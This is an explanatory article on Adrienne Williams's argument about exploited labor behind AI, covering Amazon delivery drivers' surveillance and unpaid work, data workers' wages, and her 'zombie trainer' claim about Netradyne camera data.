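# Adrienne Williams on the exploited labor behind AI systems

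## Adrienne Williams's career, writings and central claim

Adrienne Williams is an American labor organizer and researcher who writes about the people whose work and data go into artificial intelligence. She taught junior high school and then delivered packages for an Amazon contractor before becoming a research fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in December 2021. Williams states her position most fully in an October 2022 essay for the magazine Noema, written with Gebru and the sociologist Milagros Miceli.

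In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru argue that AI systems depend on millions of people who do repetitive work for low pay under close electronic surveillance. They conclude that ending this exploitation, chiefly by supporting workers who organize across borders, should be central to AI ethics, and that talk of sentient machines distracts the public from it. In her own later articles, Williams extends the claim to people who unknowingly supply data without pay.

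### From the classroom to the delivery van

Williams comes from Richmond, California, and taught there for Summit Public Schools, a network of charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of the local school district. In the speech Spectre printed as *Passing the Whip to Bezos* (2020), she called the network the creation of Diane Tavenner and Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg. She made a narrower claim in a later op-ed for Visible Magazine, *What Senator Cory Booker gets wrong about Black people and AI*. There she wrote that the "personalized learning" platform her school used was created by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, through which Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan fund education projects.

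Williams detailed her complaints about that platform on the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. In *Billionaires, Influencers, and Ed Tech*, she told its hosts, Bender and Hanna (2024), about pupils who spent five or six hours a day online, got headaches and back pain, and learned little. When schools elsewhere objected to the same software, she said, they were always told that their teachers were using it wrongly. Summit also had teachers mentor pupils and type up the conversations on work computers. After one girl told her that the authorities might deport her father, Williams saw how easily such notes could reach the government. In the Booker op-ed, she contrasts the school's 99 percent graduation rate with its 16 percent proficiency rate in mathematics. The gap is striking, but it doesn't show that the software caused it without figures for comparable schools. She also alleged in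 2020 that Summit falsified grades, which only school records could confirm or refute.

Williams started organizing in 2018, while still teaching, according to her DAIR profile, *Adrienne Williams*. In her 2020 speech, she said she quit Summit and started driving for Amazon to clear her head.

Her biographies give no dates for the driving job, but news reports narrow it down. *Coronavirus hits Amazon contractors hard*, an AFP story published in The Asian Age in May 2020, describes her as a 42-year-old single mother who had stopped work in March, when her daughter's school closed, and who joined a protest outside an Amazon warehouse in Richmond on May 1. The Intercept reported that by July 13 she was driving again after a bout of heat stroke. In her 2024 op-ed *Zombie Trainers and a New Era of Forced Labor*, Williams writes that she left a month before Amazon made AI-powered cameras mandatory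 in its vans. Amazon introduced the consent forms for those cameras in 2021, so she probably left around the start of that year.

During those months she helped found Bay Area Amazonians, a group of Amazon workers. She told Liberation News that the group planned to drive a caravan of cars to a warehouse in San Leandro on August 1, 2020, with a petition to close the building for cleaning and give everyone in it two weeks of paid quarantine. She also said that she did not consider herself an organizer and could not have imagined this life six months earlier. This seems slightly inconsistent with the 2018 date in her profile, but perhaps she only later saw her efforts at the school as organizing. She began organizing publicly in 2020.

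By October 2022 Williams was at DAIR. Gebru had founded the institute a year after she was forced out of Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team. Its funders included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. In DAIR's announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), Gebru said that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth" and that research should start from the communities that live with the technology. Williams, a former driver whose published biographies mention no research degree, fits that plan well. She also holds a fellowship from Just Tech, a program of the Social Science Research Council. According to the council's *Adrienne Williams*, her project there is to interview Amazon drivers and build a calculator that shows each of them how much unpaid work they are owed for. DAIR still lists her as a research fellow, and the latest dated evidence of the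 post is from October 2025.

### Main writings and appearances

Some of this work is hers alone and some is joint, and the joint texts are on the whole the more cautious.

- October 2022: Williams, Miceli and Gebru published the Noema essay, and Williams and Gebru discussed it on public radio in KQED's *The Fight for “Ethical AI” and the Hidden Laborers Behind Artificial Intelligence*.
- September 2023: Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, described the unpaid work of ordinary users, people who pose as AI systems, and the treatment of data workers in poorer countries.
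- Undated: in her op-ed for Visible Magazine, Williams, writing alone, answered Senator Cory Booker's call to include more Black people in AI by arguing that they are already at its center, as the people under surveillance.
- 2024: Williams, again alone, coined the term "zombie trainer" in Newsweek for someone whose activity trains AI systems without their knowledge or pay.
- November 2024: Williams was the guest on Bender and Hanna's podcast episode about AI in schools, where her words are her own and the hosts' commentary is theirs.
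- October 2025: Williams, Alex Hanna and Sandra Barcenas published *Driven Down*, a DAIR report on surveillance and unpaid work among Amazon drivers, which Muldowney and Hanna (2025), in *How Amazon Is Laying Off Some Workers While Spying on Others*, introduced to their readers.

### The essay's two targets

The Noema essay appeared on October 13, 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Williams and her co-authors open with that year's main AI story, a Google engineer's statement that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. They call the idea of superintelligent machines with their own agency "far from reality", a judgment about the systems of 2022, which were much weaker than today's. They complain that such stories fill the news while the people who label the data and deliver the parcels are left out.

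They also criticize their own field. Researchers in AI ethics, they write, have mostly worked on transparency, model fairness and "debiasing" data, which means correcting training data so that a system does not treat some groups of people worse than others. Williams herself calls for this work in the Booker op-ed, but in the essay she and her coauthors dispute that it should be the top priority. A developer could make a face recognition system equally accurate for everyone and still have built it unfairly. They mention Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who supply selfies, labeled by race, gender and age, for this kind of system.

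Williams and colleagues also make an economic case for putting labor first. They reason that if companies could not buy labor so cheaply, AI systems would cost more to build, and companies would spread harmful ones more slowly. Better conditions for workers would then protect everyone else as well. Whether higher wages would slow deployment depends on how much of an AI system's cost goes to this labor, a figure the essay does not include. If the share is small, a company could double every labeler's pay and hardly change its plans.

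### Why machine learning came to need cheap labels

Data work is the human labor of producing, labeling, checking or moderating the data used to build AI systems. It includes drawing boxes around cars in street photographs, reading a text passage aloud into a microphone, and deciding whether a video is too violent for a social network. Machine learning requires so much of this labor because of how programs are trained. A typical image recognition program can't recognize a cat before training. During training, it receives a picture, guesses what it shows, compares the guess with a label supplied by a person, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this for a huge number of pictures, and someone has to have labeled each one.

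This was a serious obstacle until about 2009. That year, the computer scientist Jia Deng and his collaborators released ImageNet, then the largest collection of labeled images. Its pictures came from the internet and its labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where a customer splits a big job into tiny tasks and pays strangers for each one, sometimes only a few cents. In the essay's example, one million images divided among a thousand people is a thousand images each. If each label takes five seconds, one person would need almost 1,400 hours, or about 35 full working weeks, while a thousand people working at once would finish in under an hour and a half. The total work is the same, but a university could now afford it and get it done in an afternoon.

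Researchers later used ImageNet for an annual image recognition contest. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat the other entries by a wide margin, and a method that most of the field had treated as a curiosity became standard. Williams and colleagues conclude that the rise of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) depended on cheap crowd labor as well as clever design. This seems historically accurate, though it leaves out the faster chips that made training these networks practical.

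The essay mentions workers who earn as little as $1.46 an hour after tax, and elsewhere an average of $1.77 per task. It doesn't say how long a task takes, so readers can't tell whether the second figure amounts to a poverty wage.

Much of this work is also ghost work, the term that anthropologist Mary L. Gray and computational social scientist Siddharth Suri use for undervalued, hidden human labor behind apparently automated services. The two categories overlap, but data work is defined by what it produces and ghost work by being hidden. Williams and Miceli give the example of workers in Madagascar who watch security camera feeds day and night for a product sold as AI. They also cite a survey of 2,830 European AI startups, 40 percent of which showed no evidence of using AI, as a sign of how common such disguised labor is. This evidence is less convincing, because a startup that falsely advertises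 AI may be using hidden workers but may just as well be running ordinary software.

### How Amazon manages drivers it does not employ

Williams and her co-authors include delivery drivers in their essay about AI because software manages them and because their work may supply data for machines that will one day replace them. Using software to assign, time, score and discipline work is called algorithmic management, and the essay describes it in very different workplaces. Moderators in Kenya who checked videos for Meta through the contractor Sama had 50 seconds to decide about each one, however long it was, and surveillance software kept track. In Amazon's warehouses, scanners and cameras record how long each worker takes, and managers compare that with a standard time calculated from everyone's data. An app called Mentor scores drivers for driving violations.

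Most of these drivers work for a delivery service partner (DSP), a contractor that delivers Amazon packages under Amazon's rules and branding. The DSP hires, supervises and fires the drivers. Amazon provides the packages and software, and can end the DSP's contract. "We don't work for Amazon, even though I wear an Amazon uniform," Williams told AFP in 2020. Amazon counted some 800 DSPs worldwide at the time. By 2025 there were nearly 400,000 drivers, according to Wilkins in *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire*.

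The arrangement made it hard to find out who owed her anything. She said her DSP promised health insurance but did not provide it. Someone told her that Amazon's pandemic relief fund did not cover her, then that it did, but no money came. Bloomberg's *Amazon Trump Settlement Win Showed Just How Tough Delivery Drivers Have It* (2026) describes the arrangement as shielding Amazon from liability for road accidents and for workers' claims of unpaid wages. It also makes it easier for Amazon to avoid bargaining with a union. When the drivers of one DSP, Battle-Tested Strategies, signed up with the Teamsters union in 2023, they began a years-long legal fight to prove that Amazon was their joint employer, meaning that it legally employed them along with the contractor.

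The Noema essay calls delivery drivers "gig workers", which blurs the distinction between employees and independent contractors, who have different rights. DSP drivers are employees, even if Amazon is not their employer. *Amazon Drives Low Wages*, an October 2025 survey brief from Harvard's Shift Project, notes that Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver in their own time as independent contractors, have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. A DSP driver who does unpaid work can claim back wages, though a court may have to decide who must pay them.

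### What her own experience can establish

Williams's time in the van gives her writing detail that an outside researcher would struggle to get. The best example is the seat belt, which drivers fasten and unfasten between 90 and 300 times a day. At five seconds a time, 300 stops would take 25 minutes, so she and many of her colleagues buckled the belt behind their backs. The sensor registered a fastened belt and drivers kept to the schedule, but they were no safer. One honest witness is enough to show that a safety system can fail in this way and to explain why a sensible person would defeat it.

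Her account of the heat is the same kind of evidence. She told Liberation News that the inside of her van had reached 122 degrees Fahrenheit with the air conditioning on, that her stops were too close together for the van to cool down, and that an ambulance once had to take her away. She told Wilkins that a question appeared on her scanner at the end of each shift about any dangers she had encountered. She said she always answered it but never saw anything change.

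None of this can show how common a practice is. "Many of her colleagues" means people Williams knew at one contractor or a few, in one part of California, over about a year that included the first months of the pandemic. She observed that drivers and warehouse workers were separated, but her claim that Jeff Bezos designed the business to keep them from talking to each other is an inference. She left before the cameras arrived, so her account of them relies on documents and other drivers. *Driven Down* combines her experience with in-depth interviews, which cover more workplaces but still don't show how common any practice is.

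In a Shift Project survey, 60 percent of Amazon's drivers and warehouse workers reported that technology monitored their speed and performance, a far higher share than at UPS or FedEx. The figure combines the two jobs, so the share among drivers alone could be higher or lower, but it makes it unlikely that Williams just happened to work for a contractor that monitored its drivers unusually closely.

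## Surveillance and unpaid work among Amazon delivery drivers

A shift begins when the driver picks up an Android phone at the warehouse and logs in to the Amazon Flex app with a face scan, according to Rosenblum (2026) in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*. The app lists the day's packages and the order of the stops. Drivers also use the phone, which they call the Rabbit, to scan packages. It tracks their position in real time, according to *The Worst Mile*, a report from the Strategic Organizing Center (SOC), a coalition of labor unions.

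The Mentor app registers hard stops, aggressive turns and speeding, and converts them into a driving score. Sensors in the van check the seat belt. The Driver•i, a four-lens camera made by Netradyne, sits on the windshield and films both the road and the driver. Common Dreams (2021) reported that it can detect a yawn, a distracted look or a missing seat belt. Amazon began installing it in February 2021, and drivers had to consent or lose their jobs. Williams had already left, so the following accounts of the cameras come from other drivers.

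Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that software in the camera triggers spoken warnings such as "please slow down!" and selects the clips that go to the driver's bosses, who do not watch the video live. A driver with too many of these events may have to do extra training, get fewer hours or lose the job.

The contractor also has money at stake. Johnathon Ervin, who owned the DSP Battle-Tested Strategies, testified that Amazon paid him less per package if it rated him "fantastic" instead of "fantastic-plus". Eidelson (2026), in *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, used public records requests to obtain thousands of pages of company documents from Ervin's case. They show that Amazon gave each DSP owner a ranking of their drivers and marked in yellow, orange or red the places where a driver had spent too long. An owner therefore has a financial reason to get rid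 of a penalized driver, even if the owner thinks the penalty is unfair. Amazon can also "deactivate" drivers, which bars them from delivering its packages even if the DSP wants to keep them.

### Pablo's hard stop

A driver DAIR calls Pablo saw a semi truck coming toward him in his lane. He thought the other driver had fallen asleep. Pablo braked hard, and the truck swerved away and rolled over. His DSP promptly sent him a text scolding him for hard braking. He told them to check the Netradyne video, which cleared him. His Mentor score still fell from 850 to about 650, and his manager did not know how to get it corrected. Pablo told DAIR's interviewers that next time he was "just gonna crash" to keep his score up.

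Mentor scores driving from GPS data, Wilkins reports, so it can register that a van stopped suddenly but not why. A driver who often brakes hard over thousands of trips probably follows other cars too closely, so an average score may be useful for planning training, but it is a bad basis for punishing someone for a single stop. Pablo's DSP had the video that explained the stop, but apparently nobody there could change the score.

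The devices can also subject drivers to conflicting penalties. Madeline, another of DAIR's interviewees, said drivers slam on the brakes at yellow lights, regardless of what is behind them, because the camera penalizes running a red. Mentor, however, penalizes hard stops. A driver called Johnny lost his job after the seat belt sensors failed across his DSP's vans and his own sensor went off seven times, although he said he was wearing the belt. Williams and her colleagues had shown the opposite failure by buckling their belts behind their backs without setting off the sensor.

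Drivers have complained of such errors since the cameras arrived. The Next Web (2021) reported penalties for glancing at a side mirror, and OnLabor (2021) described a driver whose camera flagged him as at fault whenever another car cut him off. It also reported that Amazon typically did not respond when drivers and DSPs contested a penalty. Amazon told Eidelson that both can dispute anything they consider inaccurate.

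These stories don't show how often Amazon's cameras make mistakes, and even quite accurate cameras could produce many such stories. Rosenblum puts the number of drivers in the United States at a quarter of a million. If the cameras wrongly flagged each driver just once a month, there would be three million false alarms a year. A working appeals process would therefore matter even if the cameras rarely made mistakes.

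### What *Driven Down* found

Pablo, Madeline and Johnny appear in *Driven Down*, the DAIR report that Williams co-wrote. *Driven Down* argues that workplace technology lets Amazon underpay drivers, hide some of their work, worsen bad conditions and avoid responsibility for those conditions. DAIR interviewed drivers from around the country and changed their names to protect them from retaliation.

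The report found that the technology increased drivers' workloads and punished them unevenly. It also concluded that the apps reduce safety because drivers rush and skip breaks to keep up. Johnny's route once led into an active wildfire near Big Bear Lake in California. He says that when he told dispatch, Amazon replied that he should deliver what he could. Elizabeth, another driver, said she lost her only privacy when she discovered cameras in the back of the van, where she used to change tampons because her route left no time for a bathroom stop.

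Amazon collects complaints, most recently through a web form called Project Cheetah. Johnny said it never worked, and Elizabeth said fixes could take months. Williams, who left before the form existed, told Wilkins it was a "red herring" used to monitor workers who might want a union. The drivers' accounts suggest that the form is useless, but they don't show why Amazon built it.

DAIR makes five recommendations:

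- Amazon should answer directly for the people who deliver its packages.
- It should sharply cut back surveillance.
- People should check the routes that software plans, or plan the routes themselves.
- Drivers should be able to report dangerous customers without penalty, and Amazon should stop delivering to those customers.
- People should review customers' complaints about drivers before any punishment follows.

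Pablo's case suggests adding a person with the authority to correct a score.

Neither Wilkins nor Muldowney and Hanna say how many drivers DAIR interviewed or how it found them. A labor organizer who finds interviewees through her own contacts will hear from a larger share of drivers with grievances than a random sample would include. The interviews are good evidence that the penalties exist and of how they work, but showing that the apps reduce safety overall would require crash or injury data.

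Eidelson found some independent support, though, from a dozen drivers at other DSPs in three states. They described the same constant surveillance, with quotas that reached 30 stops an hour in some cities. Amazon called such descriptions false and unrepresentative. It said that it sets no fixed quotas, that routes include breaks, and that drivers finish the vast majority of routes on time or early. But finishing early doesn't show that drivers had time for those breaks, since they may have done it by skipping lunch and urinating in bottles.

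### When homework becomes wage theft

Wage theft is failure to pay workers what they are legally owed. Williams and Miceli apply the term to the lessons that drivers must complete after a Mentor infraction. They call these lessons "homework" and say that drivers do them outside paid hours. DAIR also applies the term to stand-up meetings, the short briefings that DSPs hold before drivers set out.

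Federal law has a fairly clear test for this. Under the regulation 29 CFR 785.27, an employer can leave training or a meeting unpaid only if all of these conditions hold:

- it takes place outside the employee's regular hours,
- attendance is voluntary,
- the content is not directly related to the job, and
- the employee does no productive work during it.

Mentor homework fails at least one condition, because a lesson on braking is directly related to driving a van. It probably isn't voluntary either. Drivers told Williams and Miceli that ignoring it could get them fired, and under federal rules, attendance isn't voluntary if employees have reason to believe that skipping it will harm their position. Deion Steppes, a former driver for Ervin, testified at a 2025 labor board trial that Amazon took him off the road because he had not completed a five-minute training video. He said he spent days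 trying to log back in to watch it, then went weeks without pay until Amazon reactivated him.

The stand-up meetings are about the job too, and a driver can hardly skip them. Amazon gives DSP owners talking points for the meetings and tells them to leave time for its own presentations. The legal question is therefore whether drivers are already on the clock when the meetings start. A DSP that starts paying before the meeting is not stealing wages, and with thousands of DSPs, practice surely varies. If the phone and app used to monitor drivers also store the times of log-ins and completed lessons, a driver could compare those times with the hours on a pay stub.

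Amazon or a DSP might answer with *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk*, a unanimous Supreme Court decision from 2014. Workers at Amazon warehouses had sought pay for the time they spent in security screening after their shifts, about 25 minutes by their account. The court refused because an activity must be an integral part of the work the employee was hired to do to count as paid work, and the employer's requiring it isn't enough. That reasoning could defeat a claim for time spent waiting at a gate. It is much less likely to defeat a claim about driving lessons, which are closer to the job and have their own regulation.

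Drivers have also brought a class action in Washington State over missed rest and meal breaks, which Axios' *Delivery drivers sue Amazon for wage theft* (2022) describes. According to the complaint, state law entitles a worker to ten extra minutes of pay for each missed rest break. These are allegations, and whether drivers are owed pay for missed breaks is a separate question from whether they are owed pay for homework.

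### How much money is involved

DAIR's *Worker surveillance and wage theft* puts the cost at $2,500 to $2,600 for stand-up meetings and $1,875 to $7,800 for Mentor, but doesn't state the period or the assumptions. The figures for the meetings are probably annual. For example, a driver who earns $20 an hour and does 30 unpaid minutes a day would lose $2,500 over 250 working days, or $2,600 over 260.

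The Mentor range is harder to accept as typical. Over the same number of days, it comes to between $7.50 and $30 a day. The upper figure equals an hour and a half of homework every working day at $20 an hour, or one hour at an overtime rate of $30. A driver with frequent infractions might have a week like that, but a whole year seems unlikely, since the only lesson whose length is on record took five minutes.

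The amount a driver could recover also depends on her paid hours that week. If the half hour comes on top of 40 paid hours, federal law requires time and a half, and the $2,500 becomes $3,750. A driver with 35 paid hours could get nothing under federal law. She earns $700 for 37.5 hours of actual work, or $18.67 an hour, and most federal courts would find no violation because that is far above the federal minimum of $7.25. Some states are stricter. California, where Williams drove, requires pay for every hour worked.

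In the Shift Project survey, 46 percent of Amazon's drivers had been in the job for less than a year, so an annual figure overstates what many of them have lost so far.

### Amazon's drivers compared with those of UPS and FedEx

The Shift Project brief also found that drivers averaged $19 per paid hour at Amazon, $25 at FedEx and $35 at UPS. Part of the gap with UPS reflects seniority. Starting pay was about $17 at Amazon and about $21 at UPS. More than half of the UPS drivers had stayed at least ten years and earned close to $40, while pay at Amazon hardly rose with experience. Among Amazon's drivers, 26 percent had gone hungry in the previous month because they could not afford enough food.

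The brief supports Williams well on monitoring. About 60 percent of Amazon's drivers reported a leaderboard at work, and about as many reported frequent feedback on their speed from a device. Both shares are roughly double those at FedEx. The difference is smaller for monitoring of work quality, which 75 percent of drivers reported at Amazon, 60 percent at UPS and 55 percent at FedEx. Heavy surveillance of drivers is therefore common in the industry, though Amazon does more of it than UPS or FedEx.

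These numbers come from only 279 Amazon drivers, some of them Flex contractors, who answered Facebook and Instagram advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about six points. People who are unhappy at work may also be more likely to answer. But the Shift Project recruited workers from all three companies in the same way, so the comparison is more reliable than any single percentage.

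The pay figures are also becoming outdated. In 2025, Amazon announced that it would contribute another $1.9 billion, which it predicted would help DSPs raise drivers' average pay to nearly $23 an hour, about the starting pay for full-time union drivers at UPS.

### Injuries and crashes

Amazon says the cameras are for safety, but Williams and her co-authors argue in the Noema essay that the pace of work injures drivers. They cite a rate of 18.3 injuries per 100 drivers in 2021. A group of senators used the same estimate in a January 2024 letter, which Vote Smart's *Baldwin Joins Bipartisan Group of Senators in Calling Out Amazon's Mistreatment* (2024) reproduces. The estimate comes from data that employers filed with the federal workplace safety agency. The rate was 38 percent higher than the year before, which implies about 13 injuries per 100 drivers in 2020.

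The rise in the injury rate in the year the cameras arrived does not show that the cameras did harm. Work injuries include strained backs and dog bites, which no dashboard camera would prevent, and one pandemic year is a poor baseline for another. The rate is also five years old, too old to describe current conditions.

The Next Web wrote in 2021 that there was no evidence that the cameras made drivers safer. They may reduce some dangerous behavior, such as texting at the wheel, while penalties for checking a mirror or braking for a truck may undo part of the benefit. If Amazon released the data, an outside researcher could check whether the cameras prevent crashes by comparing crashes per mile in similar vans with and without the system.

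Amazon demonstrated "smart delivery glasses" in October 2025 as a way to show drivers directions and delivery instructions. Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026) warns that the glasses may soon extend the monitoring to every moment of a shift.

### Who employs the drivers

According to documents from Ervin's case, Amazon approved each new hire, assigned the routes, chose which companies could change the oil, and set rules for drivers' breath and fingernails. At the same time, it instructed DSPs to emphasize to drivers that they were not Amazon employees. This level of control makes it hard to believe Amazon's claim that DSPs "make decisions about who they hire and how they operate their businesses". The company replies that its contract terms are common in the industry, and one DSP owner in New York compared the arrangement to running a fast-food franchise.

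In September 2024 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to unionize, issued a complaint that treated Amazon as a joint employer of Ervin's drivers. The case went to trial a year later. In April 2026 the agency's new general counsel, Crystal Carey, who had previously represented Amazon as a private lawyer, agreed to settle it. Amazon would give the drivers two weeks' pay and post a notice promising not to threaten workers at the warehouse or retaliate against them, but it would admit nothing and would not count as a joint employer. A judge approved the deal on May 18, and ten days later the Teamsters asked to appeal to the board in Washington, most of whose members President Trump appointed.

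The settlement leaves open whether Amazon was the drivers' employer, so it isn't evidence that Williams is wrong about this. Law professor Andrew Elmore told Eidelson that the evidence for joint employment was "unusually strong". The case also concerned union bargaining, and a court would apply a different law to decide who owes a driver back pay.

Supporters of the drivers have meanwhile turned to cities. New York's proposed Delivery Protection Act would require companies like Amazon to employ their drivers directly. Mayor Zohran Mamdani backs the bill, according to *Mayor Mamdani Joins Push to Reclassify Amazon Delivery Drivers as Employees* (Dellinger, 2026). Amazon says the bill could force it to consider moving delivery operations out of the city. Supporters were still campaigning for the bill in late November. *DSA and union leaders push bill to recognize Amazon delivery drivers* (World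 Socialist Web Site, 2026) objects from the left that even the original version would leave Amazon in control of the pace of work and the surveillance.

The Shift Project data suggest that this objection is right. Amazon's warehouse workers, whom it employs directly, are about half as likely as its drivers to have had a shift canceled in the past month and are more likely to get paid sick leave. But they earn slightly less per hour than the drivers, and they report leaderboards and automated feedback on their speed just as often.

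## When supplying data for AI counts as exploited or forced labor

Amazon's drivers earn a wage for driving, but in her Newsweek op-ed, Williams argues that they also do a second, hidden job of supplying data for AI. She calls people who do this "zombie trainers," includes refugees, prisoners and schoolchildren among them, and says their work is forced labor.

These people are in different positions. A data worker in Nairobi sells labor to a labeling company, and the dispute is over pay and conditions. A delivery driver earns a wage for one job while a camera collects data that may serve another business. A child who uses a school app, or a mother who phones her son in prison, has no employer in the arrangement. "Exploited" may be the right word for all of them, but for different reasons.

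### What data workers earn

The Noema essay's evidence on data workers predates ChatGPT. It reports take-home pay as low as $1.46 an hour and a limit of 50 seconds for a Kenyan moderator to judge a video. In 2023 Williams and Miceli added that contractors in the United States were paid $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya were paid less than $2 an hour for similar tasks with the same client. The Kenyan workers also had to sort graphic material about child sexual abuse, murder and torture.

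The essay's other pay figure, an average of $1.77 per task, is probably a mistake for $1.77 an hour. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) recorded 2,676 workers as they did 3.8 million tasks. By their main method, which counts the time between accepting a task and submitting it, the median worker earned $1.77 an hour. Half of the submitted tasks took 41 seconds or less, and at $1.77 each, a 41-second task would pay about $155 an hour. The error makes the work sound lucrative, so correcting it strengthens the essay's case.

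Much of the low pay comes from unpaid time. Workers in Hara and colleagues' data spent almost a third of their hours on tasks they gave up before submitting. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study with a similar result for platform workers in poorer countries, who worked 22.7 hours a week and went unpaid for 7.8 of them. The sociologist Antonio Casilli says there that these platforms have always depended on wage theft, because workers train on their own time. Unpaid training is wage theft in the legal sense only if someone owed the workers wages for it, and platforms usually treat them as independent contractors.

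Piecework is still common. AFP interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five labeling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 cents per task. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, March 2026) described Kenyans as still doing the underpaid work behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots. Conditions can be poor in rich countries too. In a survey of American data workers by the union CWA, only 23 percent had health insurance through their employer, and 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

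Demand for experts has grown since 2022. McGrath (2024), in *Doctors and lawyers, need a side hustle?*, reported on Kiva AI, a startup that recruited specialists overseas and paid them in cryptocurrency. Other companies advertise for "AI tutors" with graduate degrees in fields from physics to comparative literature. A specialist can usually charge more than someone who draws boxes around cars in images, so the essay's description of an "army" of workers on poverty wages no longer fits the whole industry.

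A good hourly rate does not guarantee a good income, though. Someone who earns $40 an hour but gets three hours of tasks a week makes $120. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) counted more than 5,770 job advertisements in four months from one platform, Mindrift, with only 238 different titles. Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task and doesn't guarantee any work. Many of its workers said they waited weeks or months for tasks. A Nigerian worker spent nearly three months on tests and another month waiting, and then Mindrift blocked her account with about $140 in it. The company said that the supply of tasks fluctuates with demand.

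Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that annotators with PhDs earn no more than anyone else. Casilli says platforms hired people with doctorates for simple labeling long before they advertised for tutors.

The main court fight is in Kenya, where former moderators blame Meta and its contractor Sama for damage to their mental health. In one case, thirty of them are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The dispute was continuing in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). That month Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). If Sama has little money left, a judgment against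 it may be worth little, and the moderators' compensation will depend on whether the courts hold Meta responsible. Amazon's drivers face much the same problem with their delivery service partners (DSPs).

### The startups with no visible AI

The survey of European startups that Williams and Miceli cite is even weaker evidence of hidden labor than it first appears, because of how the investment firm behind it reached the 40 percent figure.

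MMC Ventures' *The State of AI 2019* (2019) reviewed 2,830 "purported AI startups" in 13 countries and found evidence in 1,580 cases (56 percent) that AI was material to what the company offered. The firm rounded this to 60 percent, and the remaining 40 percent became the well-known figure. David Kelnar, MMC's head of research, explained in TechHQ's *40% of AI startups could be cashing in on hype* that his team had looked at websites, products and product documents. The Quint's *40 Percent European AI Startups Not Actually AI* adds that outside analysts, rather than the startups themselves, had often applied the AI label.

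Many of the 40 percent may therefore have been ordinary software companies that never claimed to use AI. A startup that secretly relied on human workers would have advertised AI on its website, and MMC could easily have counted it among the 1,580. The survey doesn't measure hidden labor in either group.

### Can the best job available be exploitative?

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when that person gains from the deal. A boat owner who charges a drowning man $10,000 for a rescue leaves him better off and still exploits him.

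The philosopher Alan Wertheimer accepted this but saw a difficulty in condemning such deals, because it seems odd to blame a company more for offering a poor job than for offering none. Matt Zwolinski, also a philosopher, argues similarly about sweatshops. If people choose a badly paid factory job because it beats their alternatives, he says, a law or boycott that destroys the job takes away their best option.

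There is some evidence that data work beats the alternatives. Sama once said that it paid about $8 a day, more than its competitors. VentureBeat's *Sama aims to bring greater equality to crowd labeling of datasets* describes a three-year randomized trial in Nairobi, in which people who received training and a place in Sama's hiring pool had lower unemployment and higher earnings than people who received only the training. The World Bank found that online microworkers in poorer countries could earn more than the local minimum wage, though this depends on a steady supply of tasks. A moderator can also develop post-traumatic stress disorder even if their income rises, as incomes did in the trial.

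Williams and Miceli call it a myth that $2 an hour is fair pay in Kenya, Syria or Venezuela. They say such wages barely cover survival and leave nothing for a child's education. They think pay should depend on the nature of the work and the value it generates, wherever the worker lives. Mindrift, by contrast, bases its rates partly on each region's cost of living.

Suppose an hour of labeling is worth $10 to a client and the labeler's next-best job pays $1. Any wage between those amounts makes both better off. At $2, the labeler gains $1 and the client gains $8. Zwolinski's argument explains why banning the deal would hurt the labeler, but not why the wage should be $2 instead of $5.

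His argument also relies on workers knowing what they have chosen. Murgia says in *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms* that they often don't know who the client is, what system they are training, or what others earn for the same job. She spoke to dozens of data workers over two years, and none realized that they might be training their own replacements.

Williams and Miceli are right to ask how the gains are split, but they don't say how to measure the value of the work. Removing one label from a million hardly changes an AI model, while removing all of them may leave it useless. An hour of labeling is therefore worth almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the comparison. Williams and Miceli also don't say what should happen if equal pay leaves clients with no reason to hire in Kenya. Sama's liquidation shows that workers could lose their jobs, though it doesn't make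 the moderators' claims less justified.

### The zombie trainer argument

Williams's main example of zombie training is the Netradyne camera in Amazon's vans. Her argument has five steps:

1. The cameras record the roads that drivers travel.
2. Netradyne and its partners use the recordings to build maps for self-driving cars.
3. Nobody tells the drivers, whose job descriptions and consent forms don't mention it.
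4. Collecting such data is a job that a company would otherwise have to pay for.
5. An employer who profits from a job hidden from the worker is using forced labor, by way of fraud.

The cameras film the roads, and Netradyne has tried to sell maps. It partnered with Hyundai MnSoft to make high-definition maps for Hyundai's next generation of vehicles, according to Vision Systems Design's *Netradyne and Hyundai MnSoft partner on HD map development* (2019). Hyundai's venture arm then invested in Netradyne in October 2019 to use the company's data for mapping and automated driving, according to Autocar Professional's *Hyundai partners Netradyne to access 350 million miles of road data* (2019). Three months later, Netradyne announced in a press release (2020) that it had analyzed 500 million miles of driving and that the data was "powering" the development of autonomous vehicles.

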